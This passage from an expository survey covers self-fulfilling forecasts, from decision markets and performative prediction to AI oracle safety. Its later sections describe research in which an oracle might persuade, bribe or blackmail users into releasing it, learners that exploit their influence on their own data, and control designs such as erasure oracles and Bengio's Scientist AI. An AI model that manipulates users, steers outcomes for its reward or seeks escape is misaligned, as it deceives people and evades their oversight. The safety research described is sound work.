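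Commitment is no problem here, because the decision maker wants to follow good advice. The size of the payments is also less of a problem, since in theory any positive share will do. In practice, a very small share gives the expert little reason to do research, and other interests easily outweigh it. An expert who privately stands to gain $10,000 if the decision maker takes B would need more than 4% of the $1 million to recommend A. With a large share, the decision maker pays for luck and for benefits that would have come without any advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* studies a decision maker who doesn't know what the experts' information costs them and wants to pay enough to make them acquire it without paying far too much. Paying a share also requires a result that somebody can measure and divide, which is straightforward for a company's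 profit but much less so for the benefits of a public policy.

### Trials with learning programs and human traders

Wang and Pfeiffer used the random-choice scheme to train computer programs in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and, like a decision maker, sees the result only for the one it chose. The options in this paper were two urns. Each urn was either good, with two thirds red balls, or bad, with one third. Between 3 and 15 programs each saw one ball and took turns adjusting the current forecasts. The decision maker then chose the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and gave the programs a logarithmic score divided by the probability of the choice it had made.

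The programs learned to report almost exactly what a perfect statistician would have reported after seeing all the balls. They did as well as a single program that received every ball. The single program needed more training as the number of balls grew, but the group did not. The decision maker still did worse than the ideal, because it chose the less promising urn one time in ten.

When Wang and Pfeiffer switched to the max rule with a single program, most runs still ended in honest reports. But in some, the program learned to understate its forecast for the other urn after seeing a red ball, so that the decision maker would choose the urn the program had information about. Doing the same after a blue ball would also have increased its earnings, but no program learned to do so. A blue ball makes an urn look worse, so the program would have had to understate the other urn's forecast by a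 lot, and smaller understatements tried during learning reduced its earnings.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports the main experiment with human traders, who were Americans recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk. There were two urns, each with 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and the decision maker wanted to draw a black ball. The traders knew the contents of both urns and traded in one market for each urn over eight paid rounds. Nearly half of the candidates failed a test on the rules and could not take part. Those who passed earned an average of about $2.49 for around 15 minutes.

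In the first experiment, each participant traded alone against an automated market maker under one of four rules. The decision maker either drew from both urns, picked one by a fair coin toss, picked the one with the higher price, or picked at random with better odds for the urn with the higher price. Traders manipulated prices only when they were alone, could move prices far enough, and knew that the choice would follow the prices exactly or very closely. The second experiment used only the coin toss and the higher-price rule, and each participant traded alongside one other trader. The manipulation disappeared.

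Teschner and colleagues conclude that manipulation may matter less in practice than in theory, and that random choice can do more harm than good. In their data, the price-weighted lottery led to more wrong decisions than following the higher price. Their results are decent evidence that ordinary people don't find Othman and Sandholm's manipulations on their own when somebody else might trade after them. They are weaker evidence about professionals with a lot of money at stake, who would have time to work out the overshooting trick, which is safe even if others trade later. They are also weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' repair, which guarantees honest reports only from traders who understand both the lottery and the matching payments.

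In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present. When managers only suspected manipulation, they trusted the market less and chose worse policies, even if all the traders were honest.

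## Machine-learning models that change their own data

A bank that scores loan applicants with a statistical model can change the applicants themselves, whereas an expert who advises decision makers changes only which option they try. In an example from the 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, which began the machine-learning line of research, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes default more likely. Next year's data then include defaults that this year's model helped cause, and the bank trains its next model on them.

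Perdomo and colleagues introduce a *distribution map*, D(θ), to describe this. It gives the data that result when somebody deploys the model with parameters θ, the list of numbers that defines the model. These data include people's characteristics, such as income, as well as their outcomes. The map is like the reaction function f(p), but for a whole population. The bank doesn't know the map and can only deploy a model and see what data result. The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which leaves out reactions that build up over time.

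A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula, in the loss and in the data, which leads to two definitions of a good model. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model has a lower loss. Retraining on those data gives the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk.

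A bank can check whether its lending model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use, training a new model on that data and comparing the two. It can't check in this way whether the model is optimal, because the data don't show how borrowers would have reacted to a different model.

### Learning and steering

Suppose a bank publishes the same forecast p for a group of similar borrowers, and their true chance of default is then 0.2 + 0.5p. The bank starts with a forecast of 0, and 20% of them default. It retrains and forecasts 0.2, and 30% default. Further retraining gives forecasts of 0.3 and then 0.35. The forecasts converge to the fixed point, 0.4, with each retraining halving the remaining distance.

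The expected Brier loss is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). With f = 0.2 + 0.5p, the squared terms cancel and leave 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Published forecast | True chance of default | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.24 |

The stable forecast is 0.4 and the optimal one is 0, even though 20% of the borrowers default when the bank forecasts 0. The bank started at the optimal forecast, and every round of retraining increased its loss.

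Each round nevertheless looked like an improvement. After forecasting 0, the bank had data in which 20% of borrowers defaulted. On those data, a forecast of 0 had a loss of 0.20, and a forecast of 0.2 would have had a loss of 0.16. So the bank switched to 0.2, expecting a loss of 0.16, but defaults rose to 30% and the loss was 0.22.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects by writing the performative risk of a new model θ as a sum, where φ is the model now in use:

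The performative risk of a model θ, written PR(θ), equals its loss on D(φ), the data that result from deploying a model φ, plus the change in its loss when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ).

Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the second. When the bank moved from 0 to 0.2, learning reduced its loss from 0.20 to 0.16, but the shift in the data added 0.06. Suppose the bank has settled at 0.4 and somebody proposes going back to 0. On the current data, a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the forecast in use, so any analyst judging by that data would reject the proposal. But if the bank tried it, the shift in the data would reduce the loss from 0.40 to 0.20.

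In this case steering also helps the borrowers, since fewer of them default, but with other numbers it can hurt them. If the true chance of default is 0.3 + 0.5p instead, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at a forecast of 1. A bank that cared only about its prediction error would choose that forecast, raising the default rate from 60% to 80% to cut its loss from 0.24 to 0.20.

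### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges. It uses three constants:

- *Strong convexity*, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. A high γ means that the data pin the best model down firmly.
- *Smoothness*, β, measures how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when the data change.
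- *Sensitivity*, ε, measures how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the bank example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds, with ε at half the limit.

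The proof compares two models a distance d apart. Deploying them produces two sets of data at most εd apart. For any given model, the slope of the loss therefore differs by at most εβd between the two sets. At the best model for the second set, the slope on the second set is zero, so the slope on the first set is at most εβd. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best model for the first set is then at most εβd/γ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same single point from any starting model, by a standard result called Banach's fixed point theorem. The factor for the bank is 0.5, so its distance to 0.4 halved each time.

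Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the theorem needs each of its assumptions, by finding a failure for each one they dropped:

- If sensitivity is too high, retraining can run away. Suppose that a model predicts a number θ and the outcome is then 1 + θ. Every retraining raises the prediction by 1, and no stable model exists.
- If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can flip between extremes however weakly people react. Their example is a loss that is a straight line in θ, with θ limited to values from −1 to 1. The best θ is always at one end, and deploying it produces data for which the other end is best.
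- If the loss has a kink, so that its slope jumps when the data barely change, retraining can also jump back and forth forever.

If people react too strongly to a forecast, retraining may never reach the correct one, even when it exists. Suppose drivers react to a traffic forecast so strongly that f(p) = 1 − p. The fixed point is 50%, but if a service starts by forecasting 30%, jams occur 70% of the time. It then forecasts 70%, jams occur 30% of the time, and the forecast keeps alternating between the two. Later researchers have looked for more stable procedures. A survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), lists variants that prevent large jumps between rounds or combine the results of several earlier rounds. In the traffic example, moving only halfway from 30% towards 70% would reach the fixed point in one step.

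The newspaper that forecasts a bank run breaks the condition in another way. Its reaction function has a slope of about 1.2 at the 60% fixed point, but less than 1 at the other two. If the newspaper retrained repeatedly, its forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above, so the first forecast would determine whether the bank was likely to survive.

Perdomo and colleagues ran simulations using 18,357 real credit records. Simulated borrowers could adjust three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky to the bank's model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the borrowers reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. Only the weakest reaction tested met the theorem's condition, so retraining can also settle in cases the theorem doesn't cover. The simulations don't show how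 strongly real borrowers react, because Perdomo and colleagues set the strength of the reaction themselves.

Strong convexity is a serious restriction because a neural network's loss has many separate dips as a function of its parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, partly avoid this by measuring sensitivity in terms of predictions instead of parameters. Two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions, and if people react only to the predictions, both networks produce the same data. With this change, retraining can converge even if the loss is not convex in the parameters.

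In practice, each retraining also uses samples and costs money. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner borrow Grunberg and Modigliani's terms and call an update *public* if the firm deploys it and *private* if it doesn't. A firm can deploy an update after every new data point, or make many private updates before each public one. The second approach needs fewer deployments but more data, and it tends to converge faster when people react strongly.

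### What changed from economic forecasting

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the retraining theorem an algorithmic counterpart to the 1954 existence theorem. The retraining theorem gives a procedure for reaching a stable model without knowing how the data change in response to a model, but that response must be weak as well as continuous.

They list three differences between machine learning and the economists' setting. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction about each person. Its predictions can change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. The model is also chosen from a limited family and may fit even fixed data badly, whereas the economists assumed that a forecaster could predict perfectly if the forecast stayed private.

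Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the gap between stable and optimal models to the limited family of models. This can't be the full explanation, because the bank in the example could publish any probability and its stable and optimal forecasts still differed. They differed because default depended on chance. Even a correct forecast of a 40% chance of default leaves an average Brier loss of 0.24, which the bank can reduce by making default rarer. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account of the 1954 theorem, the forecaster predicts a number that follows exactly from the forecast, so a correct forecast leaves no error to reduce.

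### Where retraining leads

A firm that retrains can lose by ending up at a stable model instead of an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is small when people barely react to the model. For the bank, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can even converge to the worst model available. This happens in the bank example if the true chance of default is changed slightly, to 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining from 0 then gives 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 and converges to 0.5. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. The best forecasts are 0 and 1, each with a loss of 0.20. The bank would see its forecasts match the default rate exactly and have no sign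 that anything was wrong. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether anyone outside would agree.

They also found that the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the distribution map meets a further condition. The graph of the risk then has no hump, so a firm that keeps adjusting its model to lower the risk will reach an optimal one. If ε is above that level, the graph can have a hump with the stable model at the top. The original bank example, with ε = 0.5, is exactly at the boundary, which is why its loss is a straight line.

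To find an optimal model, the firm has to anticipate people's reactions instead of just responding to them. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map from several deployments, then choosing the best model for that estimate. The bank, for example, would charge some customers different rates to see how the rates affect defaults.

### How far a platform can steer people

The gain from steering depends on how much one firm's model can influence people. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a way to measure this influence. For each action open to a firm, such as a new ranking algorithm, they take the average change it would cause in the participants' data. The firm's *performative power* P is the largest of these averages. An investigator can choose which people and which changes to count, and doesn't need to know the firm's aims,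 its prices or the boundaries of its market.

If a firm trains on its existing data and ignores its own influence, its performative risk is at most 4LP above the optimum. A firm with no power therefore gains nothing from steering. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price. For a powerful firm, the bound can be very loose. If the bank forecasts 0.4, it could raise defaults from 40% to 70% by forecasting 1 instead, so its power P, counted in changed outcomes, is 0.3. The bound then allows a gain of up to 1.2 from steering, which is more than the highest possible Brier loss. The actual gain is 0.04.

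Hardt and colleagues then examined how competition affects a firm's power, using a model in which people spend resources to change their characteristics and win a firm's approval. People will spend up to the extra value they get from the service over their alternatives, so a monopoly can have a lot of power, and good alternatives reduce that power. A firm has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to each person. When two firms offer identical services, each firm's power falls to zero in equilibrium.

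They also considered many firms that share the public evenly, each taking its own influence into account when choosing a model. As the number of firms grows, the model they all choose approaches one that would be stable for a monopoly. If the firms collude, they choose one that would be optimal for a monopoly. So retraining on current data isn't necessarily naive, since a small firm can hardly do better.

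Measuring power requires an experiment, or at least a natural one. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results in the background to imitate changes to the search engine's algorithm. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently moving results down could distort traffic at the first position by as much as 66%. To apply this figure to a shopping-comparison site, they assume that Google supplies 80% of the site's search referrals, that 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and that the average effect is a fifth smaller than 66%. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 30% of the site's traffic that Google could influence. They call this estimate conservative, but only one of the four numbers came from the experiment.

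A firm whose search engine favours its own shopping service is steering people to increase sales, which has little to do with making them predictable. Performative power covers both kinds of steering because it measures how far a firm could change people's behaviour, whatever its reason.

### Correct forecasts for any reaction

The retraining theorem doesn't cover people who act on a threshold, such as school counsellors who give extra help to every student whose forecast falls below a cut-off. Perdomo's randomised forecasts, which only have to pass a chosen set of tests, work for such cases as long as the forecasts change outcomes but not characteristics.

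Each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's characteristics x and the forecast p. Forecasts pass the test if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. The simplest test sets c to 1 always, so it requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome. Perdomo formalises the goal of the 1954 papers this way. Other tests can check the forecasts separately for women and men, or for forecasts near 20% and near 70%. Forecasts that pass a collection of such tests are *multicalibrated*.

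The method comes from *online calibration*, in which a forecaster plays many rounds against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. Known algorithms keep their average errors small whatever the opponent does. The public is a much weaker opponent, because it reacts to forecasts without trying to make them wrong. A guarantee against every opponent therefore covers every possible reaction function, including those with jumps.

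One of these algorithms, K29, shows how this is possible. Before each round, the forecaster adds up the past errors y − p for every possible forecast p, giving more weight to similar people and to forecasts close to p. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low, and a negative total that they have been too high. The forecaster publishes a p for which the total is zero, so that the next error can't add to an existing bias. If the total is positive at p = 1, the forecaster publishes 1, and if it is negative at p = 0, the forecaster publishes 0. Otherwise the total goes from positive at 0 to negative at 1 and crosses zero somewhere in between. This is the same argument as in 1954, but applied to the weighted total of the forecaster's own past errors, which is continuous in p because the forecaster chose smooth weights. It therefore works even if the public's reaction to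 the forecast is discontinuous.

After n rounds with real people, the forecaster has n forecasting rules, one from each round, and picks one at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Perdomo proved that this is the best possible rate, the same as for forecasts that affect nothing. The computing time is also similar. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, passing the right tests also makes the forecasts performatively stable.

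The strength of the guarantee depends on the tests, though, and K29 requires tests that vary continuously with the forecast. The coin-tossing epidemic forecaster passes such tests only because they treat 49% and 51% as nearly the same. A test that treated them as unrelated would show that an epidemic always follows a forecast of 49% and never follows one of 51%.

Perdomo himself objects that forecasts can pass every continuous test and still be as bad as possible. In his example, when the forecast is p, the true chance of the event is p + 0.01 if p is at most 50% and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a random mixture of 50% and a number just above it passes all the tests to any desired accuracy. Its expected squared loss is about 0.25, and because the forecast hardly varies, it explains none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster always published 0, the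 event would happen 1% of the time and the loss would be 0.01.

The forecast of 0 scores well because it removes nearly all of the variation, but it doesn't explain any variation either. A forecaster who wanted to explain variation could toss a coin for each person and publish 0 or 1. Half of the people would then experience the event. The forecasts would be right 99% of the time and account for 96% of the variation, even though the forecaster knew nothing about anybody and was assigning outcomes at random. The example is extreme, because people do almost exactly what the forecast says. When reactions are weak, the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models limits the damage.

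This work completes the programme of 1954 in one sense, because it shows how to find forecasts that meet a stricter standard, and to do so efficiently and without assuming continuity. But Perdomo argues that the 1954 papers set the wrong goal, because a forecast that matches the outcome may have helped to make that outcome bad or needlessly hard to predict. He concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes.

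Someone then has to decide in which direction to steer outcomes. If the bank whose borrowers default with probability 0.3 + 0.5p minimised prediction error, it would steer them towards default. Perdomo notes that a loss function can favour some outcomes over others instead of rewarding accuracy. If the bank's loss were the number of defaults, it would publish 0 and bring the default rate down to 30%, but borrowers could no longer learn anything about their risk from its forecast.

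## AI systems that only answer questions

Perdomo's conclusion that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes is close to what AI safety researchers had long feared from systems far more intelligent than their users. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that there is no strong reason to think artificial intelligence will stop at the human level. A superintelligent system would have great power over the future, and its goals might be flawed. An oracle, which can only answer questions, would have less of that power. They examined various ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

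Much of the danger from an oracle comes from its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagined a perfectly sealed-off oracle that could influence the world only by what it told people. A clever enough oracle might still persuade, bribe or blackmail its users into releasing it, or give harmless-looking answers whose effects eventually led to its release.

Nobody knows how easily a machine could do this, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer leads to its escape, and escape brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will then give that answer, whatever the question. They proposed two designs meant to be safe even under these assumptions.

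### Answers that nobody reads

In the erasure design, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call the *counterfactual oracle*, the oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. After the oracle has answered, a random draw decides what happens next:

- Usually, the engineers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does anybody read the answer.
- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic program stores it, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

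If the chance of erasure is e, the oracle's expected reward is e times the score it expects when nobody reads the answer. Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect the event, and an unread answer can't, so the oracle does best by reporting its true belief. An answer that tricks people into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is fixed at zero by the time they read it. Like the lottery in a randomised decision market, the design occasionally requires users to accept something they would rather avoid, in this case losing an answer.

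The guarantee requires that the oracle cannot tamper with the program that scores it, and that the question has an answer this program can check without human help. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when nobody sees the oracle's answer.

Users must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could predict that they would read the second oracle's answer, and its forecast would then include the effects of that answer.

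Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. A published forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

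If a company would earn 6 when nobody sees a forecast, a perfectly trained oracle forecasts 6. Once that forecast is published, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Every profitable company whose forecast is published likewise earns 30% more than predicted. The forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training under the erasure design does not search for this fixed point. The design removes the reward for manipulation by giving up accuracy when people read the forecasts.

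*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because somebody acted on them. An erasure oracle suits these questions. If asked about an epidemic, it reports how bad the epidemic will be if nobody hears the forecast, which is a sensible basis for deciding whether to act. The same paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so users don't lose real answers.

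### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits what the oracle can say. The users draw up a list of answers they consider safe, and the oracle has to choose one. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. For more general questions, the users could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

In this design, people read every answer and the oracle receives a reward for each one. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which share will do best over the next week. The oracle's reward is 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the others. Users can act on the answer straight away, and no answer on the list can let the oracle escape.

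But the oracle can still choose an answer for its effect on the outcome. Suppose only two shares are in contention. If the oracle says nothing, A has a 60% chance of doing best and B has 40%. If it names A, investors buy A and the chance rises to 80%. If it names B, investors respond more strongly and B's chance rises to 90%. The oracle gets a higher expected reward by naming B, although A was more likely to do best without a prediction. In the worst cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke write, the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". They therefore recommend asking only questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle speaks, a property they call *top answer preserving*.

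Users can't always tell beforehand whether a question has this property, because that depends on how people will react to each answer. The short list protects users from a message that frees the oracle, but not from an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy.

The list also limits how much users can learn. They might try to get around this by splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles, each supplying five binary digits of the answer. This is safe only if users can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit from their release.

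Armstrong and O'Rourke's design also requires the oracle to maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it planned ahead, it could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together led to its escape. Whether a learning system would actually ignore future rewards depends on its training.

### Steering that nobody intended

In 2019 the researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story, *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a later post that collects similar cases, the system ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended. Its forecasts about share prices and elections come true because people act on them. It also steers the world towards being easier to predict, which the uncertainty term of the Brier score rewards.

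Readers disagreed about how much such a system would have to know about itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considered a predictor that starts with only a rough picture of the world, fills in details where they improve its forecasts, and might never examine its own workings. But a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argued that self-fulfilling forecasts could arise anyway, for example through a belief in "superpredictors". A system that had learned that a certain source is always right, and that this source is about to announce a price rise, would have good reason to forecast one, even if it didn't recognise that the source was itself.

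Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the first experiments on this question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, testing whether learning programs would change their own data when doing so improved their scores. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, and *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable enough learner to act on it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A program with a hidden incentive behaves well, but an apparently harmless change to its training can reveal the incentive.

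In one of their tests, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it makes the next round easier to predict.

An ordinary learning program adjusts its predictions to reduce the error in the current round, so its predictions settled near zero and it passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then changed only the training method, not the scoring rule. They added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had an easier task in the next round, so they looked better and the method copied them.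 With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the program to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the program gives up reward now to improve its own future circumstances. Programs without the additional selection process again nearly always passed, and large populations with it often failed.

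Cooperation also arose without selection over longer periods. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from experience, involves no selection among learners, yet it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. The program tended to repeat its previous move, so it mostly compared defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, with cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperating therefore looked at least as good, although the program was meant to ignore the future. This resembles the superpredictor case, since the learner wrongly treats a correlation with its own behaviour as a fact about the world.

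Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles and is scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles they saw came back less often. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60%, and caused less at lower accuracy, which suggests that only fairly competent learners could exploit their effect on users.

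Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's improvements benefit a competitor. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time under some combinations of small populations and frequent selection. Context swapping did not work on the simulated news site.

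These results show that an accuracy score alone doesn't determine whether a system will steer people. Simple retraining doesn't account for the gains from steering and, if it converges, leads to a performatively stable model. A process that compares models after each has influenced its own data can find those gains, and a company does this when it keeps whichever version of its product performs best in use. The results don't show how much real recommendation systems steer people, because Krueger and colleagues built the shifts in users' interests into the simulation.

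### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the *Scientist AI* in 2025 to block that route. The central component in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a predictor trained on a fixed data set. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement deserves given initial assumptions and all the data.

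The data set separates facts from what people have said. A measurement or a proof counts as a fact. For a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website, the data set records only that the society made it, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. This separation is supposed to stop the predictor from imitating people, who often speak to get something.

Bengio and colleagues require that the effects of the predictor's answers never act as a reward, whether in the training objective, in each update or in the choice between saved versions of the predictor. Population-based training on live data would break this rule, because it selects learners partly for the effects of their earlier predictions. The designers may add the observed effects of a published answer to the data for a new training run as ordinary observations, but those effects can't influence the current run.

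The argument applies to one training run at a time. If developers compared several generations of predictors by how well they did in use and kept building on the best, they would bring back the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied.

The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and it treats each answer as an *intervention*, something set from outside. In the example of the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, suppose newspapers in the past printed a 90% chance of a run only when a bank's books were in bad shape. A predictor that treated its own forecast as evidence might reason that, if the newspaper prints 90%, the books must be bad. If it treats printing as an intervention, it concludes that printing 90% will alarm depositors, but it doesn't change its view of the books, because printing a forecast can't affect what condition they were already in.

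This gives every question asked during training a single correct answer. The predictor can be asked what will happen if the newspaper prints 10% and what will happen if it prints 90%, and neither question requires it to find a fixed point. The difficulty comes back when somebody has to decide what to print. For a published forecast q, Bengio and colleagues require that

q = the predictor's probability of the event if q is published.

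The newspaper has three such forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. An outer program, called the *scaffold*, chooses among them. Its criteria must be explicit and open to audit, and one suggested criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the scaffold prints 10%. If no forecast meets the requirement, as in the epidemic example, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

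The scaffold can also withhold an answer. Before publishing, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of harm compared with publishing nothing. Suppose a run has a 70% chance if the newspaper prints no forecast. Printing a forecast of 90% would raise the odds from 7:3 to 9:1, nearly a fourfold increase. If that increase exceeds a limit set in advance, the scaffold publishes nothing.

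The design therefore does steer outcomes, but the steering happens in a program that people can read. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to have no preference among outcomes, so that any preference in the system is one somebody wrote down.

### What the safety argument assumes

A predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident, because training passes through many imperfect versions before it approaches the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor as one that would raise the odds of a specified harm above an acceptable limit even when the scaffold can withhold its answers. They group predictors by how well they score on the training objective and prove that

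probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C limits how much training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines if C exists, and most of the argument is about why C and R should be small. Bengio and colleagues say that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, for a chatbot to gradually damage the mental health of 100 users, the predictor has to misjudge 100 critical moments for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for finding that combination of mistakes.

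That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A predictor with one false belief, for instance that a certain style of conversation is harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues present the number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the possibility of a shared cause makes it much harder to know how small R is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

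The argument also needs the following:

- The initial assumptions and the data set must be neutral, and nobody may have chosen them to produce a harmful result.
- The scaffold must keep the system safe over a long series of answers when it relies on the ideal Bayesian posterior. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, since many small increases in risk can add up.
- Somebody must specify the harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and don't try to resolve it.

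Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the outcome. Under their definition, the predictor must treat two futures alike if they are mirror images of each other and equally likely at the outset. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. No predictor that meets the definition can drive the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to drive it equally to −5. But it may drive the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. It could do this by forecasting 75% when the number is below zero and 25% when it is above, which would also earn a better Brier score than forecasting 50% throughout. The definition therefore doesn't rule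 out every kind of steering towards predictability, which they list as a limitation.

Their conclusions don't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious questions, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact. They offer a set of requirements and a theorem about systems that meet them, but no algorithm for sorting the data into facts and claims.

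### Choosing among true answers

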